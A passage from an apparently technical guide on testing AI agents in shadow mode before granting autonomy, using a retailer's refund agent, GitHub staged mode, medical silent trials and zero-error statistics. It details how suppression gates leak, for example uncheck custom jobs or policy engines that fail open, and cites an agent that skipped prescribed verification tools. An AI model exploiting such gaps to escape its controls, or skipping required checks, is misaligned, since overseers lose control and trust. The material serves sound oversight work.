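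*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) counts a claim about an agent as auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the claim. "Every refund the agent would have issued in March met version 12 of the returns terms" could qualify, unlike "the agent is safe". Even a well-specified claim can become undecidable if a required record is lost, so the gate should write the records itself and number them consecutively to make any gap visible.

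The evidence field is also useful when a source turns out to be wrong. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each side effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record leaves a limited set of effects to correct. Shadow mode has no side effects to correct, but if Tuesday's payment data were faulty, the vendor could find the decisions that relied on that data and exclude those decisions from the error rate.

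The gate can't fill in the last field at the time of the decision, so the vendor has to add it later from the retailer's payment records, without changing the original entry. GitHub advises saving the prediction when the agent makes it, not reconstructing it from logs, and recording whether a person or an automated process made any later correction. If a script refunds everyone after a pricing error, the refund doesn't show how a clerk would have judged this complaint.

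If people and agents share an account, it may be hard to tell their actions apart. *The Integrator Advantage* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from AI agent activity, and recommends giving each agent its own identity.

### Customer data in the logs

Shadow-mode records contain complaints, purchases and payment details, as well as decisions that nobody carried out. If the agent proposes closing an account for suspected fraud, a clerk who reads the log may start treating the customer as a suspect, even though no one has checked the claim.

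*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends records that are tamper-evident enough for an audit but minimal enough for privacy, with access and retention set by role. Developers may need detailed steps and errors, and auditors may need policy versions and overrides, but an affected customer should see only the action that concerns her. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* likewise treats the audit trail as a valuable asset that needs access controls and a retention policy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a given purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

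For the retailer, the log can store the two charges and a link to the ticket without copying the whole complaint. The accounts team may not discover a wrong refund until it reconciles payments 30 days later, so the retailer might keep full records for 45 days as evidence. It might then replace the customer and order numbers with codes and keep only the structured fields for a year. The vendor also needs to be able to find one customer's records if she asks for a copy or for their deletion.

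### Simulated cooldowns and budgets

When the software records an action without executing it, the problem remains. If no clerk has dealt with a double charge, an agent that checks open tickets every hour will propose the same refund every hour. In live operation, the first refund would start the cooldown, reduce the budget and appear on the payment record, but none of this happens in shadow mode unless the software simulates it.

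Suppose customers A, B and C are owed $64, $40 and $90. Their complaints arrive shortly before 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and staff deal with all three in the afternoon. The retailer wants a 24-hour cooldown for each customer and a daily budget of $150.

| Check | Agent proposes | Log without simulated counters | Log with simulated counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | Pay A | Pay A; $86 left |
| 10:00 | A, B | Pay A and B | Refuse A (cooldown); pay B; $46 left |
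| 11:00 | A, B, C | Pay A, B and C | Refuse A and B (cooldown); hold C for a person (budget) |
| 12:00 | A, B, C | Pay A, B and C | Refuse A and B (cooldown); C is already waiting |
| Total | 9 proposals | 9 refunds, $556 | 2 refunds, $104; 1 held |

Without the counters, the log records three decisions as nine refunds, totalling more than five times what the agent would have paid. If only the decision on A was wrong, the true error rate is one in three, but the log contains four wrong refunds out of nine. Tickets that stay open longest are counted most often, and these may well be the difficult ones.

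Simulating only one of the counters can also produce a misleading log. With a budget but no cooldown, the repeated refund to A at 10:00 would reduce the remaining $86 to $22. The gate would then hold B's $40 refund, and the log would show the agent paying A twice and not paying B. The shadow run also needs a simulated approval queue, so that C's held refund at 12:00 doesn't appear as a new one every hour.

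*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* uses a state vector to evaluate rules that depend on earlier steps. The vector is a compact summary of everything those rules need from the agent's history. In shadow mode, the gate should update this summary as if each approved action had run. For example, when it checks that no earlier refund was made, it should count simulated refunds, because otherwise the check would pass every time.

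The simulated counters have to stay separate from the live ones. If the retailer already let the agent issue refunds of up to $20 on its own while larger ones ran in shadow mode, a shared budget would let simulated refunds use up the money for real ones. The simulation can start from the live balance but should never change it. When a clerk later pays a refund that the simulation has counted, the software should match the two so that it doesn't count the money twice.

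### GitHub's staged mode

GitHub's Agentic Workflows run AI agents that can, for example, report bugs or propose code changes. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agent can read a project but only request changes to it. The system holds these requests until the agent finishes, filters them, and passes those that remain to a separate job with permission to write.

GitHub's *Staged Mode* uses the same separation for previews. When a developer adds the line "staged: true", the workflow runs in full, but the last job describes each change in the run's summary instead of making it. For a bug report, the preview includes the title, text and labels. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft that contains the current rules, prohibits write calls in staged mode but allows reads for validation.

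This design mostly avoids the stub problem. In both live and staged runs, the agent receives "success" as soon as the system records its request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* states that this response confirms only that the request was recorded. Because the agent gets the same response in both modes, staging doesn't change its next step. However, a live agent can't respond to a failed write because it has already finished by then.

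A developer can also stage only one type of output, such as previewing code changes while the agent posts comments for real. The retailer could likewise keep refunds in shadow mode while the agent tags tickets. However, a setting for one type overrides the workflow-wide setting, so if someone has set comments to run normally, the agent will still post them when the whole workflow is staged.

Mixing staged and live outputs can also produce false statements. An agent might post a live comment saying that it has proposed a fix when the fix exists only as a preview. GitHub lets the agent declare that one output depends on another, but doesn't require it. If the agent declares that the comment depends on the fix, the comment will fail, because a staged result never counts as success.

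A preview may also skip some of the checks that a live action faces. An issue with too many attachments fails in staged mode just as it would live, but a preview for Jira, a separate task-tracking product, needs no credentials and contacts no server. The preview can therefore look perfect even if the workflow's Jira password is missing.

*Staged Mode* states that the workflow skips every write, but this does not cover custom jobs, which developers write to reach services such as Slack. The system passes each custom job a variable that is "true" in staged mode, and the job has to check it. The quick-start example in GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* lacks this check, so a developer who copies it unchanged could send real Slack messages in staged mode. The full example includes the check but sends the message whenever the variable is not "true", including when it is missing. It would be safer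 to send only when a setting is explicitly set to "live".

### Shadow mode or policy dry run?

A policy dry run, unlike shadow mode, lets the agent's actions go ahead. Authensor's *SafeClaw Simulation Mode Reference* documents a product that works this way. The product's setup program recommends "simulation" for new installations. In one sample record, an agent issues a command to delete a folder. The simulated effect is "DENY" but the actual outcome is "ALLOWED", so the command runs and deletes the folder.

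ShadowAudit's *Observe Mode Rollout* describes a similar mode that logs every decision and blocks nothing. By contrast, the "dry-run" mode described in ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* executes no tools and returns a placeholder. ai-tool-guard's separate "simulate" function checks recorded tool calls against a set of rules, also without executing them. A mode's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate what it does.

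| Product | Name of the mode | Do the agent's actions run? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Staged | No, if custom jobs check the setting |
| Katta | Shadow | No, for registered tools |
| ai-tool-guard | Dry-run | No |
| Authensor | Simulation | Yes, all of them |
| ShadowAudit | Observe | Yes, all of them |

ShadowAudit's name is especially easy to misread because "observe" in the tiers described earlier means the agent executes nothing. If the retailer's operator wants a trial without payments but chooses a policy dry run by mistake, the agent can still pay refunds. Authensor recommends running its simulation for at least 24 to 48 hours. In two days the agent could pay 120 refunds worth up to $12,000, including every refund the new rules would have stopped.

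The opposite mistake, putting a live action into shadow mode, also causes harm. If the agent already issues refunds and the vendor does this to test a new rule, the log will list each refund as "would execute" but the agent will not issue it, and up to 60 customers a day will wait for their money.

A policy dry run is useful when an agent is already live and the operator wants to add a rule without disrupting it. The existing rules should stay in force during the dry run. SafeClaw's simulation suspends all its rules at once, and Authensor recommends returning to simulation if enforcement causes disruption. An operator who did so because of one faulty rule would suspend all the others too.

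### How actions escape, and how to test for it

Shadow mode only suppresses calls that pass through it. Katta's library, for example, misses any call that the agent's code makes directly to an email function. The remedy is to keep the credentials away from the agent, which also protects the live gate. If the shadow agent has a read-only credential and no other network route, a call that bypasses the suppression will fail instead of sending money.

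Read-only access doesn't prevent every effect. Opening a message can mark it as read, so a clerk overlooks it. A credit check can leave a trace on the customer's file, and some services charge for each lookup. Katta's library can't separate reading from writing in a tool that does both, so it either suppresses the whole tool, which deprives the agent of real data, or lets the write through. The vendor has to check each read tool and split or suppress those that change something.

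Notifications are easy to overlook because another system sends them. Suppose the retailer lets the agent tag tickets on its own while refunds are in shadow mode, and the help desk emails "Your refund is on its way" whenever a ticket gets the tag "refund". The customer would receive an email about a refund that doesn't exist. Similarly, one optional GitHub feature opens an issue before the agent starts so that users can guide it during the run, and staged mode needed a special rule to suppress that issue.

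Suppression can also fail when part of the gate is missing. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that records agent runs, checks actions with a separate program called a policy engine. If the policy engine isn't installed, NovaFabric prints a warning and allows every request except one kind of direct promotion into production. A vendor that used such a gate to hold back refunds could start paying them after a faulty installation.

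The vendor therefore has to test the suppression before trusting the log. It can place a $1 order at the retailer with its own card, arrange a second charge, and complain about it. With the agent in shadow mode, the log should show a $1 refund that the gate would have executed. The payment service, the help desk, the mailbox and the record of outgoing network traffic should show no effect from that refund. The vendor should then repeat the test with the policy engine stopped, then with the shadow setting missing, and then with the log unable to accept new entries. The refund should not go out in any of these cases.

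Finally, the vendor should run the same case live and confirm that the $1 refund appears in the places it checked. Without this step, it can't rule out that it found nothing in the earlier tests because it looked in the wrong account. The vendor needs to repeat both the shadow and live tests after each release and at each organisation, since the next customer's help desk may send emails that the retailer's does not.

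## What shadow runs can and cannot reveal

If about 50 of the agent's refunds pass the gate each day, the retailer's shadow log will hold about 1,000 after 20 days. From the log, the operator can count how often a clerk paid the same refund, how often the gate refused a proposal and under which rule, and how often a record was missing. The operator can also add up how much money would have gone out each day. If the refusals show that the agent keeps mistaking temporary card holds for second charges, the vendor can fix this before the agent goes live.

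The log can't show what an action would have led to, because nobody took it. If a clerk refused a customer the $64 refund that the agent would have paid, the retailer doesn't know whether paying it would have kept her as a customer. The log also contains no reactions to the agent. Customers may complain more often once refunds arrive within seconds, and clerks may check less carefully. The log also lacks situations that arise only from the agent's earlier actions, such as a customer's answer to a question that only the agent would have asked.

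### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have more experience with this kind of test than software vendors do. In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output, so it can't affect treatment. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) recommend such trials for collecting local evidence of performance, choosing risk thresholds and testing how a model fits into daily work.

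An older trial of an image classifier shows how much a silent run can uncover. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones will need surgery for an obstruction. The original data covered 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 patients. On a random fifth of these, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, which means it had a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one, compared with 50% for guessing.

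From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. The model's AUROC fell to 0.50 on 523 new examinations. At the team's chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so it caught all 136 real obstructions and was wrong about the other 387.

The team suspected that the cause was the new patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney or the image files. The new patients were younger and more of the obstructions were on the right, but giving the model age and side raised the score only to 0.51. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the score rose to 0.85. That figure may be too high, because the team found the fix using the same data. A better test was a second silent trial on 711 further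 examinations, in which the retrained model scored 0.91. It caught 97% of obstructions and correctly cleared 54% of the kidneys without one.

Shadow runs are good at finding faults that appear at only one organisation. For example, one organisation's payment system might list refunds as negative charges, and the billing agent could misread them even though it works correctly at the other 399 organisations.

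Kwong and colleagues could score the model because each child either had surgery or didn't, whatever the model predicted. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* could likewise compare hidden predictions for 1,052 admissions with how long the patients stayed. But Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that surgery depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences, so a model that predicted it perfectly would also predict any unnecessary operations. The trial also couldn't show whether children would have done better if their surgeons had seen the predictions. Similarly, *High Time for Pathology AI* says that a silent run in tissue diagnosis can measure accuracy, speed and technical faults, but can't directly establish that pathologists would have less work.

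Many silent trials measure less than Kwong and colleagues did. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them among 891 articles. Most reported technical scores such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the model's output against what was true of that clinic's patients. No formal guidelines exist for running these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

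The missing outcome matters most when a model recommends an action. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's antibiotic choices with doctors' in 493 past hospital admissions. The model's choices were closer to a preset framework for careful antibiotic use. The study did not evaluate patient outcomes and draws no conclusion about benefit or harm. The patients had received the drugs their doctors chose, so their recovery couldn't show how they would have responded to the model's choices.

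### Matching a human driver without driving

Research on self-driving cars has measured how much a model's performance can change once it acts. In an open-loop test, software replays a recorded drive and compares the path a planner intends with the path the human driver took. The planner never moves the car, much as a shadow agent never pays a refund. In a closed-loop test, the planner steers a simulated car, and its steering affects the situations it faces next.

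Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran both tests on 1,118 short traffic scenarios, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars replayed | Closed loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, which learned from human driving | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM, which follows fixed rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
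| Exact replay of the human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open uses only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, ignoring all other traffic, yet it matched human drivers better than more elaborate planners did. In one example, it predicts the human's lane correctly, but when it drives the car, each prediction builds on the small errors of the last and the car eventually leaves the road. IDM chooses a different lane from the human, which lowers its score in the open-loop test, but it stays on the road throughout.

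The last row shows the effect of other people's reactions. Even an exact copy of the human's driving scores lower when the other cars no longer behave as they did in the recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this test may favour rule-based planners, because the simulated cars follow similar rules. That can't explain the main result, though, because IDM scores almost the same when the other cars repeat their recorded movements.

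The choice of open-loop measure still matters for newer planners. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for these planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. Across seven of them, distance from the human's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. Another open-loop score, which checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight planners. But one very cautious planner ranked third on this score and fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for being too slow.

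Eight planners are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. Still, the comparison suggests that the retailer would learn more from checking each intended refund against the facts and its returns terms than from counting how often the agent agrees with clerks. The retailer should also watch for excessive caution. An agent that passes every doubtful case to a person will make few mistakes in the log, but the log won't show how customers respond to the longer wait.

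### Steps that depend on earlier steps

The main reason for the gap, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that open-loop tests judge a planner in situations a human driver reached, while a planner that drives must handle situations it created. The same applies to any agent whose next step depends on the result of its last one.

Suppose an agent in shadow mode would restart a slow web service, but an engineer clears a full disk instead. The agent's next reading reflects the engineer's repair rather than the effect of a restart. If the agent chooses correctly in 98% of such steps, its logged accuracy is 98%. But if it carried out a ten-step repair itself, it would make no errors in only about 82% of cases (0.98¹⁰), assuming errors are independent. The real figure could be lower, because one error can put the agent in a situation that no engineer would have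 created. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would still recover in some of the cases where it made an error.

Shadow runs of conversations have the same problem. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) distinguishes tests on a fixed set of past prompts from tests in which the model and the user produce the prompts together. If the retailer's agent would have asked for an order number but the clerk asked for a photograph, the customer's next message responds to the clerk, so the shadow run can't show how the customer would have answered the agent.

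A single $64 refund is much less affected. The agent's decision doesn't change the next customer's charges, so the cases in the shadow log are nearly the same as those it would face live, at least at first. Over time, customers may learn what the agent accepts. Suppose two of the 50 refunds a day are wrong. If ten false complaints a day start to arrive and the agent pays half of them, seven refunds in 55 will be wrong, even though the agent hasn't changed.

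A shadow run also covers only the cases that happen to arrive. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* recommends supplementing silent trials with deliberate tests in areas where guidelines are uncertain. For the retailer, the vendor could write test complaints about a parcel returned on the last permitted day, or about two genuine orders for the same amount.

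### When the agent and the clerk disagree

A disagreement between the agent and a clerk doesn't necessarily mean the agent made an error. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) studies a support agent at T-Tech that proposed actions for staff to accept or correct. From samples of 9,370 rejected suggestions, the paper estimates that 37.2% of rejections came from personal preference or concerned optional steps. The clerk may also be wrong, for example by refusing a refund under last year's returns terms.

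In other cases the clerk knows more than the agent. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes an agent that helps maintain recommendation software, reports that operators sometimes based decisions on an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that nobody had recorded in the system. Some of the agent's diagnoses made sense given the facts it had, but broke business rules it couldn't see. Similarly, a retailer's clerk might refuse a refund because the customer has just agreed by phone to accept a replacement.

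Agreement can be misleading too. In a test based on customer identity checks, *One Step at a Time* (2026) found that an agent reached 31% to 49% of its correct answers without running any of the prescribed verification tools. An agent that proposes the right refund without looking at the charges will match the clerk until a customer is mistaken. Reviewers should therefore check which records the agent read, as well as its answer.

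To find out who was right, the vendor and the operator can have people review a sample without knowing who made each decision. The following procedure would suit the retailer:

1. Draw one random sample from the cases where the agent and the clerk agreed, and another from those where they differed.
2. Show reviewers the facts recorded at the time, including the returns terms then in force, and hide everything that happened later.
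3. Present each decision on its own in a standard form, such as "refund $64, duplicate charge". Leave out who made it and whether anyone decided differently, because the agent's wording could give it away. A disputed case produces two such items, preferably for different reviewers.
4. Ask two people who didn't handle the case to judge each decision separately as right, acceptable, wrong or impossible to judge. A third person settles any difference.
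5. Reveal the later facts, ask the clerk what else they knew, and record whether the judgement changes.

The last step matters because reviewers who see only the agent's evidence can't tell what that evidence leaves out. If they approve a refund and then change their minds on hearing about the phone call, the agent's reasoning was sound but its data were incomplete. The retailer would need to record such calls where the agent can read them, because a new prompt wouldn't supply the missing information. The refund still counts as wrong, since the retailer would have lost the money.

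Suppose the agent proposed 1,000 refunds, of which clerks paid 900 and refused 100. Reviewers examine 50 of the refusals and find that the agent was wrong in 15, or 30%. They also examine 100 of the paid refunds and find one that should not have been paid. The estimated number of wrong refunds is 100 × 0.30 + 900 × 0.01 = 39, an error rate of 3.9%. Counting every disagreement as an error would have given 10%. The estimate is well above the break-even rate of about 1.6% calculated earlier, so approval by a clerk would still be cheaper. A second error among the 100 paid refunds examined would raise the estimate to 4.8%. Cases where a clerk paid and the agent proposed nothing need a separate sample, because they aren't among the 1,000 proposals.

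### Getting the missing outcomes

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded a language-model agent's intended actions in shadow and then measured the results when the agent carried out such actions. The studies that report outcomes measured them in live operation. At T-Tech, staff first approved the agent's suggestions, and the agent later began to act alone in cases where a second model predicted that staff would approve. Borovkov and colleagues report that staff time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds in a randomised comparison, with no significant difference in how correctly cases were resolved. The project's first stage recorded only what staff did, so it can't show whether a shadow run would have predicted this result.

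The most direct way to observe outcomes is to let the AI act on a small, random share of live cases. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) treats randomised experiments as the standard for deciding whether a change helps users, and argues that developers should measure how well an offline score predicts the live result. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose new versions must each pass offline tests, then serve part of the live traffic while the old version serves the rest. Customer satisfaction with the two versions is compared over the same period, so a busy holiday week affects both.

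The retailer could let the agent pay a random tenth of the refunds that pass the gate and leave the rest to clerks. This would be about five a day, worth at most $500. It could then compare how many customers in each group write again within a week, and how many refunds the accounts team later finds wrong. Assigning customers at random, rather than individual refunds, would keep the same person from dealing with both the agent and the clerks. The test would still miss some reactions, since customers are unlikely to learn what the agent accepts when it handles only one case in ten.

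Simulated customers can reduce the number of versions that need a live test. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests support agents on simulated customers who respond to the agent's messages, with simulated tools in place of its real systems. Simulated and live scores were highly correlated, but only four versions of one agent were compared. Nubank then used live tests to decide, and in one of them a model chosen through simulation raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points.

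The retailer can also start with actions that it can undo, such as tagging tickets. Applying real tags shows how the help desk and its staff respond to the agent, but good results with tags are weak evidence about how refunds would go. Refunds of up to $20 would be more relevant evidence, though customers owed $15 may behave differently from those owed $90.

Off-policy estimation uses outcomes recorded under one decision rule to estimate the results of another. *AI as an intervention* recommends it alongside silent trials, before an expensive randomised trial. A common version gives each recorded outcome a weight:

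estimated result = average of (outcome × probability of the action under the new rule ÷ its probability under the old rule)

Suppose the retailer has run its 10% live share on 1,000 refunds, 600 of them for up to $50 and 400 larger. It wants to estimate how many customers would write again if the agent paid all the small refunds and clerks handled all the large ones. The agent has paid 60 small refunds, and three of those customers wrote again. Clerks have handled 360 large ones, and 36 customers wrote again. Each of the three counts ten times (1 ÷ 0.1) and each of the 36 counts 1.11 times (1 ÷ 0.9), so the estimate is 30 + 40 = 70 repeat messages per 1,000 refunds. The retailer gets this estimate without trying the new rule, but one more repeat message among the 60 small refunds would raise it to 80.

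The method works only if the old rule sometimes took the action in question. The log contains no refunds of $150 by the agent, so their probability under the old rule is zero and the formula would divide by zero. In a pure shadow log, the same is true of every action the agent proposed. The retailer could treat the clerks' decisions as the old rule, but nobody recorded how likely a clerk was to pay in each case. Clerks may also have relied on facts outside the record. If they mostly paid customers who sounded honest on the phone, the good results of those refunds would make the agent's refunds look safer than they are.

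## Deciding how much shadow evidence is enough

The retailer has to decide when its shadow log is long enough. A blind review of the log gives a fair estimate of how often the agent makes common mistakes. Rare mistakes are harder to judge because a short log may not contain any.

### When no serious error has appeared

Suppose the agent makes 60 refund decisions a day for 14 days and reviewers check all 840. They find some small mistakes but no serious error, such as a refund to the wrong customer. Surgeons are in the same position when an operation has had no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of a simple rule from the statistician Hanley for working out how high the risk could still be.

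If each decision has a probability p of being seriously wrong, the chance of n decisions without a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of p at which a clean log would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After a fortnight of 840 decisions without a serious error, the retailer can't rule out a serious error rate of 3/840, or about 0.36%. At 60 decisions a day, that is a serious error about every five days. An agent with that rate would get through a fortnight without a serious error one time in 20.

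The 3/n approximation works for more than about 30 cases. For shorter logs, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If reviewers find serious errors, the 3 rises to about 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two, so one serious error in 840 decisions raises the bound to 0.56%.

### Looking at the log more than once

The 5% applies only to a single check planned in advance, and an operator who wants to switch on refunds will probably look more often. Suppose an agent's true rate of serious errors is 0.36%. If the retailer examines up to six separate fortnights and promotes the agent after the first clean one, the chance of promotion is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If the retailer instead checks every day and waits for any 840 clean decisions in a row, the agent will eventually pass, on average after about three months.

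The same thing happens across organisations. If the agent had this error rate at all 400, about 20 would have a clean first fortnight by chance. A vendor that promoted those 20 would be choosing them for their luck. Trying 20 versions of a prompt and keeping one with a clean log has the same flaw.

The retailer can avoid this by fixing the number of decisions before the run starts. If it wants to check the data six times, it can divide the 5% by six, which changes the 3 in the formula to 4.8 and raises the bound for 840 clean decisions to 0.57%. The stopping point can also make the bound too high. In one simulation, Decision Science News always stopped counting halfway to the first defect, and almost all of the resulting bounds were above the true rate.

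### Errors that arrive together

The formula assumes that the events are independent and have a constant probability (O'Reilly, *Case Summary*). Refunds on the same day often aren't independent. If the retailer's payment records load late one morning, the agent may misjudge many of that day's complaints for the same reason, then make no such mistake for the rest of the month.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which related cases reduce the information in a sample:

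design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in a day, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same day, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all of a day's decisions are right or wrong together. With 60 cases a day and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9. The 840 decisions then provide about as much information as 122 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.36% to about 2.5%. For ordinary wrong refunds, this is above the break-even rate of 1.6% calculated earlier, even though reviewers found no errors.

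Handling more refunds each day adds little evidence. Ten times as many would increase the effective sample only from 122 to 138, while running for twice as many days would double it. The retailer should therefore plan the run in days as well as cases, and include days that are likely to differ, such as the end of a month or the start of a sale.

The retailer can't measure how strongly serious errors cluster from a log that contains none. It can look instead at more common events with similar causes, such as small mistakes or refusals by the gate. If most of these fall on a few days, serious errors probably would too. The correction for clustering is rough when errors are very rare, but leaving it out makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

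### A limit for each kind of error

Two agents can both be right 99% of the time even if one's mistakes are wrong reason codes and the other's are refunds to the wrong customer. Average accuracy also may not show how much supervision an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

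The operator should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of error. The limits below are illustrative, and the last three columns assume that reviewers find no error of that kind.

| Error | Highest acceptable rate | Clean decisions needed | Days at 60 a day, if independent | Days with a design effect of 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund, wrong reason code | 5% | 60 | 1 | 7 |
| Refund of up to $100 that the retailer didn't owe | 1.6% | 188 | 4 | 22 |
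| Refund to the wrong customer | 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 | 345 |
| Disclosure of another customer's payment details | 0.01% | 30,000 | 500 | 3,450 |

A shadow run of about a month can provide enough evidence for the first two rows. The last row could take more than nine years, so the retailer needs another protection against that error. For example, the gate can allow refunds only to the card used for the purchase, and the reply template can leave out payment details. If the gate can't prevent a severe error, a person should continue to approve the action.

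Adding up the separate bounds exaggerates the total risk, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, combining several such conservative bounds makes the result even more conservative. If 840 independent decisions contained none of these four errors, the upper bound on each error's rate would be 0.36%, and the four bounds would add up to 1.4%. But the upper bound on the rate of all four errors together would also be 0.36%, because it would rest on the same 840 error-free decisions.

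### Evidence from other organisations

The vendor sees 24,000 refund decisions a day across 400 organisations of the retailer's size, so it could collect 30,000 in two days. However, a pooled figure can hide a fault at one organisation. If one organisation has a 5% error rate, it pays three wrong refunds a day. If the other 399 make no errors, the pooled rate is only 5% ÷ 400 = 0.0125%, or one error in 8,000 decisions.

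Hospitals have had this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, from the patient-record software company Epic Systems. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC (explained in the previous section) was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

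Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap came from the definition of a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. A vendor would make a similar mistake if it counted a refund as correct whenever a clerk had paid it.

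The model's performance also depended on the hospital. A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across published tests of the first version.

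Those results are now mainly of historical interest, although more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The second version outperformed the first in all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92.

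Even so, the sites needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. All four sites had tuned the model first, so the study doesn't show how well the model works without tuning. The study recommends that each hospital check the model on its own patients.

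For the billing agent, some evidence carries over from other organisations. If the agent understands complaints about double charges at 399 organisations, it will probably understand them at the next. But local evidence is needed to judge whether it reads that organisation's payment records and applies its returns terms correctly.

### Partial pooling and organisations with few cases

Partial pooling combines an organisation's own results with those of similar organisations. The estimate starts at the average for the group and moves towards the organisation's own error rate as its cases accumulate:

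estimated error rate = (n × own rate + k × group average) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of the organisation's own cases, and k is how many such cases the group's experience counts for. The more alike the organisations are, the larger k should be. If the group average is 1%, k is about 200 when the standard deviation of the organisations' true rates is 0.7 percentage points, and about 24 when it is 2 points.

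With k = 200 and an average error rate of 1%, a new organisation with 20 clean decisions gets an estimate of 0.9%. Using only its own log would give an error rate of zero and an upper bound of 14%, neither of which is much use. The retailer, with the 39 wrong refunds in 1,000 estimated earlier, gets 3.4%, close to its own rate of 3.9%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information in this way. A deliberately cautious figure can mislead in later calculations. For example, a vendor that assumed a 14% error rate at every new organisation would greatly overestimate its likely losses.

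But partial pooling can hide a local fault while an organisation has few cases. If the faulty organisation in the earlier example had one wrong refund in its first 20, the formula with k = 200 would give an estimate of only about 0.5%. The vendor should therefore form the group from organisations with the same payment system and similar returns terms, and investigate any serious error regardless of the estimate.

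An organisation with three refunds a day would have only 42 decisions after a fortnight and an upper bound of about 7%. It would need 63 clean days to lower the bound to 1.6%, even if the cases were independent. It can keep approving refunds by hand, which costs $3 a day at the earlier estimate of $1 each. If it wants autonomy sooner, the vendor can replay the organisation's past complaints and write test cases for its returns terms. These tests check for local faults that the group's results can't reveal.

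### nOps's scorecard

nOps publishes seven criteria that one of its products must meet before it may act alone. *Automated Rebalance* describes a feature that moves unused spending limits between employees who use Anthropic's Claude Enterprise, so that nobody runs out in the middle of a budget period. An administrator can set the feature to observe, propose changes for approval or apply them automatically. Even on the automatic setting, it can't make unattended changes until it meets all seven criteria.

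| Criterion | Requirement | nOps's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observation window | 7 days by default | Covers a full weekly spending cycle |
| Qualifying hours | 50 distinct hours by default | Shows repeated observation over real time |
| Settled forecasts | At least 1 | Compares forecasts with actual spending |
| Forecast error | 25% or less on average | The software must predict a budget before acting on it |
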